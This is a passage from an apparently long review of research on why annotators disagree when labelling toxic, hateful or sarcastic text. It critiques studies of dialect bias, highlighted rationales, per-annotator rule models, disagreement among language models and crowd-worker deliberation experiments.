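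Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also found comments in Kumar's data where the disagreement remained however they grouped the annotators. They suspect that the relevant group was missing from the five people who rated each comment. In DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations with dozens of ratings each, they could always find a group whose members agreed. That is not strong evidence that the group shares a value, because some people among so many raters will agree by chance.

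### When the annotator may not know the dialect

A gap in knowledge is hardest to tell from a gap in values when annotators label African American English. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". An outsider who labels it toxic may be unfamiliar with the idiom, prejudiced against the people who use it, or both. The outsider may instead understand the idiom and object to anyone using the word "ass".

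In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) estimated the dialect of the tweets in Davidson's dataset from their vocabulary and found that tweets in African American English were much more likely to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier they trained on those labels marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white Americans.

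They then tested whether information about the writer changes the labels. Three separate sets of crowd workers, 334 people in total and about three quarters of them white, labelled 1,351 tweets. One set saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, and the last saw the author's likely race. All of them said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was as follows:

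| What workers saw | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone. Only information about race significantly changed workers' reports of their own reactions, reducing the share of "yes" answers by about a third.

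We can't safely attribute this third to ignorance or the rest to values. Besides giving workers a fact about the dialect, the instructions told them that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave an example that African American English speakers consider harmless. Some workers may have learned from this. Others may have worked out which answer the researchers wanted, or not wanted to seem prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise.

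The 18% who still took offence may also have had several different reasons, so the figure is not a measure of value disagreement or of prejudice. The researchers chose tweets with different toxicity labels, so some were probably insults in any dialect. A note that a tweet is in African American English doesn't translate it, and a worker who doesn't know the idiom may still misread it. Workers could also reject the software's guess about dialect or race. Among those who understood the tweet and accepted the guess, some may object to swearing by anyone, and others may hold Black writers to a harsher standard.

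In their 2022 survey, Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate posts in African American English as more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. One reason may be that race is a poor measure of how well annotators know the dialect. Sap and colleagues note that non-Black people increasingly use it online and that Black people vary in how they see it. In the second study, where the posts could also contain swearing and slurs, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. Possible explanations are dislike of the dialect, dislike of vulgar words, or unfamiliarity with how speakers of the dialect use those words.

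Researchers could separate these explanations better by asking annotators to rewrite each tweet in their own words. An annotator who thinks "I saw his ass yesterday" is a comment about a man's body doesn't know the idiom, so the researchers can explain it and ask for a new label. If Ben rewrites the tweet correctly and still calls it toxic, they can show him a tweet with equally mild swearing in a dialect he associates with white writers. He probably objects to swearing if he labels that tweet toxic too, but he is applying a double standard if he finds it harmless.

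A double standard doesn't fit neatly under either values or misunderstanding. Ben might defend it openly, in which case he disagrees with Ana about what should count as toxic. Or he might be embarrassed to see his two labels side by side and change one, which would make the original label more like a mistake. The researchers couldn't tell from the labels alone which he would do.

### From prediction to cause

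Prejudice also complicates the link between labels and stated values. In the 2022 survey, annotators who believed more strongly that offensive speech should be free rated anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.47). This is surprising if the belief is only about free speech, because a person can think a post is racist and still defend the right to publish it. Some of Kumar's participants did separate the two questions. About 30% of all participants would not have removed any comment they saw, and roughly a tenth of that group had called at least one comment "extremely toxic".

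*Freedom of Racist Speech* (White and Crandall, 2017) reports eight studies with 1,624 participants, in which people with more racial prejudice were more likely to defend racist speech on free speech grounds (a correlation of 0.43). But prejudice did not predict support for free speech when the same kind of speech was aimed at coworkers. White and Crandall conclude that the defence was not principled. If the same is true of Sap's annotators, prejudice may have produced both their lenient labels and their answers about free speech. Persuading them to value free speech less would then change their labels little.

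The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Sap's and Davani's participants answered questions about their beliefs after labelling, as Kumar's did with questions about their experiences of harassment. Kumar and colleagues note that the comments may have influenced those answers. Someone who has just called a dozen comments toxic may be more inclined to remember being harassed, or to agree that people should protect each other from harm. If the questions about beliefs came first, people might try to make their labels consistent with their answers. Researchers could avoid most of these effects by running the survey and the labelling some weeks apart.

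To test directly whether annotators' beliefs affect their labels, researchers would have to change something about those beliefs. *Hate Speech and Constitutional Protection* (Cowan, Resendez and colleagues, 2002) used a suitable design. It drew people's attention either to the harm of hate speech or to the importance of free speech and studied the effects on related attitudes and values. A version for annotators would randomly assign them to read one of two short texts, then have them label comments for toxicity and report what each comment means. If the texts changed the labels but not the reported meanings, the difference would be hard to attribute to comprehension. The texts would need to avoid factual claims, since new information about the effects of insults could change labels without changing anyone's values.

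## What labels and highlighted words reveal about annotators' reasons

Researchers can use surveys to explain a disagreement only if they can still reach the annotators. For most datasets they can't, because the annotators were anonymous crowd workers who finished the job years ago. Several teams have therefore tried to infer the reasons for disagreement from the comments, the labels and, in a few cases, the words that annotators highlighted as evidence.

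This approach is cheap and can cover thousands of comments, but the researchers have to supply the explanation themselves.

### Judging the cause from the text

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) classifies the reasons for disagreement over 2,574 English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not, and had split 3 to 2 or 4 to 1. A trained linguist then read the tweets and chose the most likely source of each disagreement.

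| Category | What the linguist looked for | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Swear words, threats, divisive opinions, loaded words such as "racist" or "clown" | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguity | Sarcasm, metaphor, wordplay, rhetorical questions, reported speech | 503 | 20% |
| Missing information | Links, replies to other users, pronouns with nothing to refer to, unfinished messages | 360 | 14% |
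| Sloppy annotation | A clearly harmless tweet labelled offensive, or the reverse | 12 | 0.5% |

These shares suggest that most disagreement about offensive messages comes from annotators' beliefs and sensibilities, but the linguist put tweets under "subjectivity" because of their wording and knew nothing about the annotators except their labels. One tweet in that category is "2nd wave about to be a bitch". It would be there whether an annotator who called it offensive objects to "bitch" in any sentence, thought the guideline covered all swearing, or skimmed the tweet.

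The linguist could put the comment that divided Ana and Ben, "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol", under missing information because the text doesn't explain what "it" is, or under ambiguity if they suspected sarcasm. Both categories would be wrong if Ana and Ben understood the comment the same way and disagreed only about whether condescension should count as toxic.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, criticises the scheme on similar grounds. The scheme classifies texts and infers how annotators contributed to the disagreement from features of the text, such as a divisive topic. Every tweet in this collection was about a divisive topic, so "personal bias", the most common kind of subjectivity, could fit almost any of them.

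A further reason for doubt is that subjectivity accounts for 66% of the tweets with a 3 to 2 split and 67% of those with a 4 to 1 split. If the category picked out real differences of opinion, it should be more common among the close splits, because one person who disagrees with four others is more likely to have made a slip than two who disagree with three. It would also help to know how many unanimously labeled tweets contain the same features. At least one tweet that all five annotators called offensive does, because it includes an expletive.

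The figure for sloppy annotation is almost certainly too low, even though Sandri and colleagues point out that their crowd workers had passed strict quality control. The linguist found only 10 cases of carelessness among 1,056 tweets with a single dissenter. The linguist could spot a careless label only when the right answer was obvious, and would have attributed a misclick on a tweet full of swear words to subjectivity. At the average flip rate that Gordon and colleagues found in the Jigsaw data, about half of the minority labels on a comment that divides annotators 80 to 20 would be flips, though some flips are brief changes of mind rather than carelessness.

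Annotators who review their own work find more errors. In the review by Schouten and colleagues, annotators attributed their disagreement to error on 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. The questions concerned what a comment implied, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the linguist's. But an annotator can recognise a mistake that an outsider would have to guess at.

The scheme also has no category for a vague guideline, although Sandri and colleagues list it among the causes that earlier researchers had identified. The linguist must therefore have put disagreements caused by a gap in the guideline in another category, most likely subjectivity. The existing categories were also hard to apply. When a second linguist classified 200 of the tweets, kappa between the two was 0.59. About 40% of all the tweets received more than one category, most often subjectivity together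 with missing information, but the table counts only the first. The linguist therefore also thought that annotators lacked context for many of the "subjective" tweets.

### Different labels, same highlighted words

Highlighted words seem to be better evidence of annotators' reasons than a linguist's guess, because the annotators choose the words themselves. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes the main collection, which contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, using definitions and examples. For posts labelled hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted the words that justified the label, typically five or six words out of 23.

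*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses this collection to argue that much of the disagreement reflects different thresholds for what counts as hatred. Annotators disagreed on 950 of the 1,892 posts in the test set. On 405 of those (42.6%), they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

Mathew and colleagues treat both categories as toxic in part of their analysis, and by that definition all three annotators agreed on each of those 405 posts. Disagreement about toxicity would be in the other 545 posts, which at least one annotator called normal.

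The statistical test that Muhumuza and colleagues report shows that annotators disagreed more often about posts whose majority label was "offensive" (68%) than about hateful posts (51%) or normal ones (36%). It does not show that disagreement is unusually concentrated between "hateful" and "offensive". "Offensive" is the middle category, so annotators can choose a label that is too harsh or too mild, and careless annotators would probably produce a similar pattern.

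Muhumuza and colleagues' more interesting argument uses the words annotators highlighted. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. If Ana and Ben each highlight four words and three are the same, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Among pairs who gave different labels to the 405 posts, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The researchers reason that people who misread a post would highlight different words from everyone else, so the pairs with high overlap had apparently seen the same evidence and drawn different conclusions from it.

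But pairs who gave the *same* label to these posts overlapped about as much, with an average of 0.568 compared with 0.586 for pairs who gave different labels. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.77). The result is evidence against annotators having completely misunderstood what the post said, but not against their having clicked the wrong box, because someone who did that could still highlight the slur. The three words that annotators highlighted most in hateful posts are all slurs or names for groups. They occur in 30% of those posts, and most people would notice them.

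Some overlap is inevitable in short texts. Mathew and colleagues calculated an average overlap of 0.54 for their annotators and 0.36 for sets of five words picked at random. The random figure is surprisingly high. In a post of 23 words, two random picks of five would overlap by only about 0.13 on average, so short posts presumably raise the average. Muhumuza and colleagues also cite the 73.1% of pairs with an overlap of at least 0.3 as evidence of substantial agreement, but judging by the published baseline of 0.36, random highlighting would often reach 0.3 too.

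The way the highlights were collected is a bigger problem. Mathew and colleagues first gathered the labels and took a majority vote, then sent the hateful and offensive posts back to annotators and asked them to highlight words that could justify the *final* label. An annotator who had called a post offensive but was outvoted by the other two may therefore have highlighted the words that would make it hateful. Mathew and colleagues tried to send each post to the people who had labelled it, but this wasn't always possible, so some highlights came from people who had never labelled the post. The identical highlights that Muhumuza and colleagues call the cleanest sign of different thresholds could come from two people who were asked to justify the same label.

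Even if the highlights recorded each person's own reasons, two people could mark the same slur and disagree because they understood "hateful" differently. One post in the collection, whose final label is "offensive", uses a slur to mock young lesbians on Twitter and tells them that nobody cares about their oppression. Mathew's categories are based on those of Davidson and colleagues, who counted language meant to humiliate or insult members of a group as hate speech. The post looks hateful by that definition. An annotator who chose "offensive" may have thought that hatred requires a threat, or that "hateful" applies only to more extreme insults. If so, a clearer definition might have changed the label without changing anyone's view of the post.

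Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three annotators are too few to separate real differences in threshold from noise, and that a 2 to 1 split may mean one person misread the post, but their title makes a stronger claim than these limits allow.

Low overlap would be equally hard to interpret, because annotators can agree on a label and justify it differently, as Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Disagreeing Rationales*. Whether annotators agree more on labels or on highlights also varies by dataset. Muscato and colleagues report alphas of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights in HateXplain, but 0.75 and 0.62 in a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments labelled by two experts. Finding out whether people who highlight the same words are more likely to settle their dispute requires letting them discuss it.

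Muhumuza and colleagues also trained three classifiers, which were 80% to 83% accurate on unanimous posts but only 55% to 58% accurate on disputed ones. The classifier that modelled each annotator separately and then averaged the predictions did worst on disputed posts. They scored all three classifiers against the majority label, which one annotator in three disagrees with when the vote splits 2 to 1. Accuracy should fall on such posts whether the split came from values, carelessness or an unclear post, so the drop is little help in identifying the cause.

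### Learning a rule set for each annotator

A person's labels on hundreds of texts contain more information than their label on one. If Ana keeps marking condescending comments as toxic and Ben keeps passing them, researchers can see what kind of comment divides them. Oesterling and colleagues, who sort disagreement into operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism, automated this comparison with what they call Annotator Policy Models. They use only the labels, in three steps:

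1. A language model draws up a list of concepts that might matter, such as weapons or offensive terms, and software records which ones appear in each text. In conversations, the concepts include what each side does, for example that the user asks for advice or that the chatbot changes the subject. Each text becomes a row of yeses and noes.
2. An algorithm searches for a short set of rules that reproduces one annotator's labels. Each rule is a concept, or several concepts joined by "and". A text is unsafe if it meets any of the rules, and safe otherwise.
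3. The researchers compare two rule sets by removing the rules they share and looking at what is left.

Ana's rule set might label a comment toxic if it contains an insult or condescends to a stranger, while Ben's might do so only if it contains an insult. The two sets would differ only in Ana's second rule, so the researchers would know to examine comments that condescend to a stranger but contain no insult.

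Rules of this kind can only push a text's rating toward unsafe. This design is based on the assumption that people call a text unsafe because of something it contains, but don't call it safe because it contains something harmless, such as a mention of food. That seems right for bomb-making instructions but less so for toxicity, where an insult can be acceptable between friends or when it is quoted. The method can handle such cases only if its list includes a concept like "insult between strangers".

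Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on two simulated annotators, which they created by giving GPT-4o extra instructions. "Alice" had to treat weapons as safe, and "Bob" had to treat drugs as safe. Both labelled texts about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and the researchers fitted a model to each set of labels. As expected, the concepts that appeared only in Alice's model were all about drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's were all about weapons.

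The test was easy because the two policies were opposites and the concept list covered both subjects well. It also tested only whether the method can find what two annotators treat differently, not why. A person who thinks weapons are harmless and a person who wrongly believes the guideline exempts weapons could both produce Alice's labels, and the method would produce the same rules for both.

The rules can also be poor descriptions of anyone's reasons, even when they predict labels well. In tests on the labels of five language models and on two datasets' official labels, the rule sets correctly predicted 71% to 91% of the labels. On one dataset, the rule set for GPT-4o's labels counted any text about vaccination as unsafe. The few texts on the subject probably contained misinformation, and GPT-4o presumably labeled them unsafe for that reason, not because they were about vaccines.

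A deeper limitation comes from the first step, which gives every annotator the same list of concepts for a text. Oesterling and colleagues did this so that any difference between rule sets would reflect how annotators weigh the concepts, not what the software detected. But annotators may not all notice the same things, in which case a difference in comprehension would look like a difference in policy. Someone who regularly misses sarcasm, like the annotator in Chew and colleagues' example, would appear in the models as someone who tolerates it.

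### Diagnosing real annotators

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the models to human labels from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The dataset covers 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The same 123 annotators in the United States judged every conversation, as did a trust and safety expert. The researchers fitted one rule set to each annotator's labels and another to the expert's, then looked for rules that appeared in an annotator's set but not in the expert's.

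The researchers found that some annotators judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply, the operational failure mentioned earlier. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attributed both objections to an unclear policy.

The expert's labels determine which annotators appear to have a problem. In the published examples of all three patterns, the expert had marked the conversation safe. If the expert had judged whole conversations, the annotators who looked only at the reply would have seemed to misunderstand the task. The expert's labels also can't show whether an annotator who disagreed with them had misunderstood the task or had reasonably interpreted an unclear policy, so the researchers had to decide that themselves.

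Aroyo and colleagues' diagnosis of operational failure is open to question. Annotators were supposed to assess the chatbot's last turn, which was highlighted on the screen. But Aroyo and colleagues describe several of the questions as checking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, unfair bias or misinformation. If annotators saw similar wording, they could reasonably have judged the whole conversation, and the fault was a gap in the guideline.

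Some of the rule sets may not describe a policy. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators from their analysis for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues report using all 123. A rule-finding algorithm will tend to find rules even in hurried clicking, especially with only 350 labels per person.

To look for differences in values, they fitted rule sets to the majority votes of groups defined by age, gender, education and ethnicity. Besides the age difference over the flat-earth conversation, they found a difference between people with a college education and people with a high school education or less. In one conversation, the chatbot's comment about tea for a cough could be taken as medical advice. The college-educated group marked it unsafe, while the other group marked it safe.

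This may be a difference in values, but the groups may also have disagreed about whether such advice is harmful or about what the policy meant by misinformation. The rule that singled out the conversation doesn't help to decide between these explanations. It combines false claims, coordinated misinformation, a user who discusses a possible action and a chatbot that *refuses* to answer. It mentions neither medicine nor advice, so reading it as the group's reason for objecting would be misleading.

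Oesterling and colleagues also looked at conversations that one group called unsafe and another called safe, and measured how many were covered only by the first group's distinctive rules. They report that these rules covered many of the disagreements, though fewer for some groups. This is some evidence that the rules reflect real differences in labelling. The evidence would be stronger if they had fitted the rules to some conversations and tested them on others, because rules fitted to a group's labels will cover many of the cases where that group labels differently from others.

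The researchers did not ask any annotator to confirm a diagnosis, and they leave interviews and written explanations to future work. They did test the rules on language models, by editing unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind the label and having the models label them again. The researchers' predictions were right for more than half of the edited texts.

A similar experiment would work with people and wouldn't depend on their explanations. If an annotator seems to be judging the user's words, researchers could show them the same harmless reply after a harmless question. If the label changes to "safe", the user's words were probably the reason for the original label. The researchers could then explain that only the reply counts and show the original conversation again. An annotator who accepts the correction and now marks the reply safe had misunderstood the task. One who says that a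 chatbot should never chat pleasantly with a person who writes such things has a different objection, and may have had it all along.

### Texts that divide language models

Researchers can also investigate why annotators disagree about a text by giving it to several language models. Crowd workers get tired and click the wrong box, but such slips would not explain why unrelated models disagree about the same text. If a text divides both people and models, the text or the rule is probably hard to interpret.

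Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using 14 classification tasks from political science. The three researchers, all PhD students, and thirteen language models applied the same written rules to 100 texts per task. Then 165 crowd workers were each given one task and labelled the ten texts the models agreed on most and the ten they agreed on least.

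The measure of disagreement was $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who say yes. This is the probability that two labels drawn at random from that mix will differ, and it runs from 0 for a unanimous text to 0.5 for an even split. Crowd workers' disagreement was 0.14 higher on the texts that most divided the models than on those that divided them least, and 0.10 higher on texts that split the three students than on texts where the students were unanimous. The models also disagreed about three times as much on texts that split the students as on texts where the students agreed.

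For one task, judging whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues introduced clearer rules with guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students had written the new rules, so they may have agreed more partly because they knew what the rules meant. But most of the recent models, which had only the text of the rules, also agreed more with the students after the change. Two of the smaller models did worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were harder to apply.

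None of these texts were toxicity data. The tasks asked, for example, whether a text was about taxes, gun control or climate security, and two people can agree on that without sharing any political values. When people disagree about such questions, the most likely causes are unclear texts and unclear rules. In toxicity labelling, models could also disagree about a comment because they learned different standards in training.

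Oesterling and colleagues collected safety labels from five language models, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the texts. One of the most divisive texts was an answer to the question "How do I make a floor slippery?" that suggested water or floor wax. The answer is easy to understand, and the models had no detailed policy to apply, so they may have disagreed about what "unsafe" covers or how much caution is appropriate.

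Agreement among models is no easier to interpret. Companies may train their models towards similar standards, so the models might all label Ana and Ben's comment harmless while people still disagree about condescension. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review and to identify where the rules need work. For toxicity, that would be a reasonable way to find gaps in a guideline, but it could miss comments that the models all label in line with one side's values.

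## Experiments in which crowd workers discuss their disagreements

If Ana and Ben could talk about the comment they labelled differently, they might discover why they disagreed. If one of them overlooked a word or misunderstood a rule, they should usually agree once the other points it out. If they find they read "someone" differently, they will know why they disagree but not whose reading the researchers want. If Ben thinks adults should put up with blunt replies, he can still keep his label after hearing everything Ana says about newcomers.

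One possible test for value disagreement is to let annotators discuss their labels and treat any disagreement that remains as a difference in values. But annotators who share the same values may never agree if nobody can tell them what the rule means. Disagreement can also disappear because one annotator gave in, even though their values still differ.

### Debating questions that have a right answer

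Two well-known systems used debate to make crowd workers more accurate. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) asked workers whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a certain place. The rules aren't obvious. For example, working in a place doesn't count as living there, but holding national office does, so a sentence that mentions Botswana's president counts as showing that he lived there. Workers answered, justified their answer in writing, and then read an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer before deciding whether to change their own.

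These workers were right 71% of the time, compared with 59% for workers who only answered. But they had already reached 66% before they read any opposing argument. More than half of the gain seems to have come from having to explain an answer, though Drapeau and colleagues can't rule out that the two groups contained different kinds of people. With refinements, including a filter for workers who wrote more complex arguments, the full system reached 84%, compared with 58% for a majority vote that cost the same.

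When workers changed their answers, this was poor evidence that their first answers had been wrong. In an early prototype, bad arguments persuaded almost as many workers to abandon a correct answer as good arguments persuaded to adopt one. The researchers later wrote some of the arguments themselves. Workers who read these changed 46% of their answers, compared with 20% for those who read other workers' arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be corrections.

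In *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019), pairs of workers who disagreed could chat in real time. Individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 on the same kind of question with MicroTalk's single written argument. On a word puzzle with many possible answers, individual accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, although only 12 people took part.

Chen and colleagues also read the chats to find out why workers had changed their answers. For the questions about where people lived, they attributed 18% of the changes to learning something about the task's rules, 3% to agreeing on what a concept meant and 79% to an argument. For the word puzzle, the figures were 17%, 28% and 55%. Misunderstandings of the rules were probably rare because workers had to pass a test on the rules before taking part. "Convinced by an argument" is also a very broad category, which could include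 a person who had overlooked a word as well as one who got tired of arguing.

Both teams could check the results because they chose questions with correct answers. But if Ben persuades Ana that a comment isn't toxic, there is no answer key to show whether he corrected a mistake or talked her out of a reasonable view.

### Four stages and a third option

Schaekermann and colleagues dropped the assumption that every dispute has a correct answer. Their workers labelled sarcasm and factual relations. For the sarcasm task, they used the 40 shortest Amazon reviews on which earlier annotators had split 3 to 2. For the relation task, they used 40 sentences from MicroTalk's data and asked workers whether each stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Workers saw a definition of the relation on screen but had no formal definition of sarcasm. Neither task involved toxicity, which Chen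 and Zhang (2023) later had annotators discuss.

The experiment had four stages, which began an hour apart:

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone, highlighted the evidence and predicted whether other people would agree. Those who expected disagreement chose reasons for it from the list of six.
2. Software formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. Under pseudonyms, the members explained their labels in a text chat.
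3. They returned for a second round and had to write at least one more comment. Each then privately chose a final label, or a third option called "irresolvable", and again gave reasons for the disagreement.
4. They saw one another's final answers and explained why the dispute had or hadn't ended.

A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label from the original two. The 316 workers formed 418 groups, but some people left partway through. Schaekermann and colleagues analysed the 308 groups that still had a disagreement to discuss. In 206 of these, two members disagreed with a third, and the other 102 had only two members, who disagreed with each other.

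They don't report what share of all cases the groups resolved. The closest figure covers 136 groups that began split two to one. In about half of these, everyone ended up with the majority's label, and the rest either stayed divided or adopted the minority's. Workers seldom chose "irresolvable". Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, reanalysed the published data and counted 104 such answers among 3,320 labels, though some of the 3,320 were for texts that the workers never had to discuss.

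Schaekermann and colleagues measured accuracy on the 25 relation sentences that had an official answer. They compared the main experiment with two smaller ones. In one, 24 workers simply reconsidered their labels, and in the other, 26 did so after seeing who disagreed with them. Answers given after discussion were significantly more accurate than those from either smaller experiment, and more accurate than workers' first answers. Reconsidering without discussion made no detectable difference, whether or not workers saw who disagreed, although a small benefit would be hard to detect with so few people. The researchers left "irresolvable" answers out of the comparison. If workers chose that option when they were most likely to be wrong, leaving those answers out would overstate their accuracy.

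The improvement was small across the whole dataset. In Khadar's reanalysis, accuracy on 21 of these sentences rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. When the official answer was that the sentence did not state the relation, workers still answered that it did in about two thirds of the final labels. Including labels that nobody discussed makes the effect look smaller, but these labels also show a limit of the method, because three workers who misread a rule in the same way have no disagreement to discuss.

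### The reasons workers gave

Schaekermann and colleagues published the percentage of workers who chose a reason only if that percentage differed significantly between the two tasks. A dash in the table means that they found no significant difference.

| Reason for the disagreement | Relations, before talking | Relations, after | Sarcasm, before talking | Sarcasm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 49% | 24% | 4% | 4% |
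| Contradictory evidence in the text | 18% | 11% | 43% | 23% |
| Fuzzy definition | – | 28% | – | 43% |

The percentages before and after discussion aren't directly comparable, because only workers who expected disagreement gave reasons beforehand. Still, the tasks differed in how often workers cited fuzzy definitions, but only after people had talked. Workers who discussed sarcasm may have discovered in the chat that they meant different things by the word. Workers hadn't been good at foreseeing disputes. Fewer than 1% of their predictions were that most people would disagree, and their predictions about sarcasm were no better than chance.

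The table doesn't include "Subjective Case", the option for matters of taste. The researchers had picked sarcasm as the more subjective task, and workers did disagree more about its labels. But they weren't significantly more likely to attribute disagreements to taste when labeling sarcasm than when labeling where somebody had lived. This should make researchers cautious about calling a whole task subjective and assuming that its disagreements come from personal values.

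Missing context has a simpler explanation, which is that the instructions for the relation task prohibited workers from guessing at facts the sentence left out. In a separate analysis of resolved cases, groups that blamed their disagreement on missing context were more likely to have settled on the correct answer. Once the members noticed that the sentence didn't contain the fact they needed, they could have used the rule to decide.

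### Which disputes persisted

Schaekermann and colleagues used logistic regression to find out what distinguished resolved cases from unresolved ones. The model estimates how each factor changes the odds of resolution while the others stay the same. If $P$ is the probability that a group resolves its case, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \dots$$

where each $x$ is a factor, such as the share of members who called the case subjective, and $\beta$ is its coefficient. Raising $x$ by 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$.

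| Factor | Coefficient | Odds of resolution multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| All members call the case subjective, compared with none | −2.16 | 0.12 |
| All members blame contradictory evidence, compared with none | −1.48 | 0.23 |
| All members blame a fuzzy definition, compared with none | −1.45 | 0.23 |
| Members write equally much, compared with one writing almost nothing | −1.49 | 0.23 |
| Two against one, compared with one against one | −0.67 | 0.51 |
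| Sarcasm, compared with relations (not significant) | 0.61 | 1.84 |

Suppose a group of three has a 60% chance of resolving a case when none of its members calls it subjective. In the model, this falls to 42% if one member calls it subjective, and to 15% if all three do. If nobody calls the case subjective but all three blame a fuzzy definition, the chance is 26%. The difference between 15% and 26% doesn't mean much, because both coefficients have wide margins of error.

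Disputes tended to persist whether workers attributed them to taste or to an unclear definition, so a dispute that persists doesn't necessarily reflect a clash of values. Two people who mean different things by "sarcastic" can understand each other and still disagree, because neither has the authority to decide what the researchers meant. One worker in the relation task explained that the group had looked up the definition and "that made the answer clear", whereas workers in the sarcasm task complained that they had nothing to look up. If a researcher had given them a definition during the discussion, some of those disputes might have ended at once.

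It is also unclear whether the reasons workers gave led to the failure to agree or resulted from it. Workers chose these reasons after the discussion, in the same stage as their final label. Someone who has argued through two rounds without changing anyone's mind may well conclude that the matter is one of taste. Calling the dispute subjective would then be a result of the deadlock and only weak evidence of its cause. The reasons workers gave before the discussion would be a better basis for prediction, but the researchers used the later ones in this model.

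The estimates are also probably less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The researchers had as many as 16 groups debate each of the ten most ambiguous cases in a task, so many groups discussed the same few texts. They also chose which factors to keep with an automatic procedure, and this tends to make the remaining factors look stronger than they are.

The procedure dropped the overlap between opposing members' highlighted words, which didn't help predict whether they would agree. Muhumuza and colleagues took overlapping highlights as a sign that people had different thresholds. If they were right, disputes with overlapping highlights should be harder to settle than those in which one person has overlooked something. The result comes from disputes about sarcasm and factual relations, so it doesn't refute their interpretation for hate speech, but it gives researchers little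 reason to rely on that interpretation.

### When agreement isn't persuasion

A resolved dispute was not necessarily a misunderstanding, either. Many do seem to have been misunderstandings. Workers described rereading a review and realising that it was a joke, or having someone point out a detail they had missed. But other disputes may have ended because someone gave in.

Groups were more likely to resolve a case when one member did most of the talking. The others may have deferred to whoever typed the most, but easy cases might produce the same pattern. If Ana points out that Ben has misread a word, she writes two sentences and he writes "oh, right", while people who can't agree both keep typing. In the relation task, lopsided groups that reached agreement were also more often correct, so the talkative member must often have had a good argument. Nobody can check whether the agreed answer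 is correct for sarcasm or toxicity.

Another result points more clearly to deference. Workers could say that someone with more expertise might see something in the text that they couldn't. Groups whose members gave this reason but still reached agreement were more likely to be wrong, so people who doubt their own judgment can apparently agree without having found the answer.

Money may have encouraged this. The researchers promised each member an extra 50 cents for every disputed case on which the whole group chose the answer an expert would give. Workers earned $6 for completing all four stages and could earn up to $5 more from as many as ten disputed cases. They didn't know the expert's answer, so they could only agree with one another and hope to be right, and a single member who held out would cost everybody the bonus. In the end, few cases had an expert answer, and the researchers paid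 the bonus to every group that had agreed on one of the two labels.

The researchers took steps to discourage workers from agreeing without being convinced. The expert's answer could also be "irresolvable", members chose their final labels privately, and workers with few disputes got other texts to label, so agreeing early saved no work. The researchers also tested for groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. In groups split two against one, the majority's label won only about half the time, so they concluded that their design discouraged groupthink.

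That test is weak because it doesn't distinguish groups that stayed divided from groups that the minority won over. If 68 of the 136 groups had adopted the majority's label, 58 had stayed divided and 10 had adopted the minority's, the majority would have won exactly half the time and the design would have passed. Yet the majority would have prevailed in 87% of the groups that agreed. It would be more informative to compare how often a lone dissenter gave in with how often one persuaded the other two.

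Groups of two against one agreed less often than pairs, even though a person should feel more pressure from two opponents than from one. This is weaker evidence against conformity than it looks, because three people are less likely than two to give the same answer even if nobody influences anybody. If they all tossed coins, two would match half the time and three a quarter of the time.

Experts can also reach a consensus that is hard to interpret. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues asked three certified sleep technologists to identify the sleep stage in 1,920 half-minute recordings of patients' body signals. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the recordings and met to discuss 30 of these. They could declare a case irresolvable, but they reached a unanimous decision on all 30.

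Over the whole dataset, the technologists agreed with one another about equally well. But on the 30 discussed cases, their original labels matched the final decisions to very different degrees, with kappas of 0.63, 0.50 and 0.02. The third technologist's original labels had almost no relation to what the group decided. This person may have been wrong about most of these recordings or may usually have given way to the others, and the unanimous decisions are compatible with both explanations.

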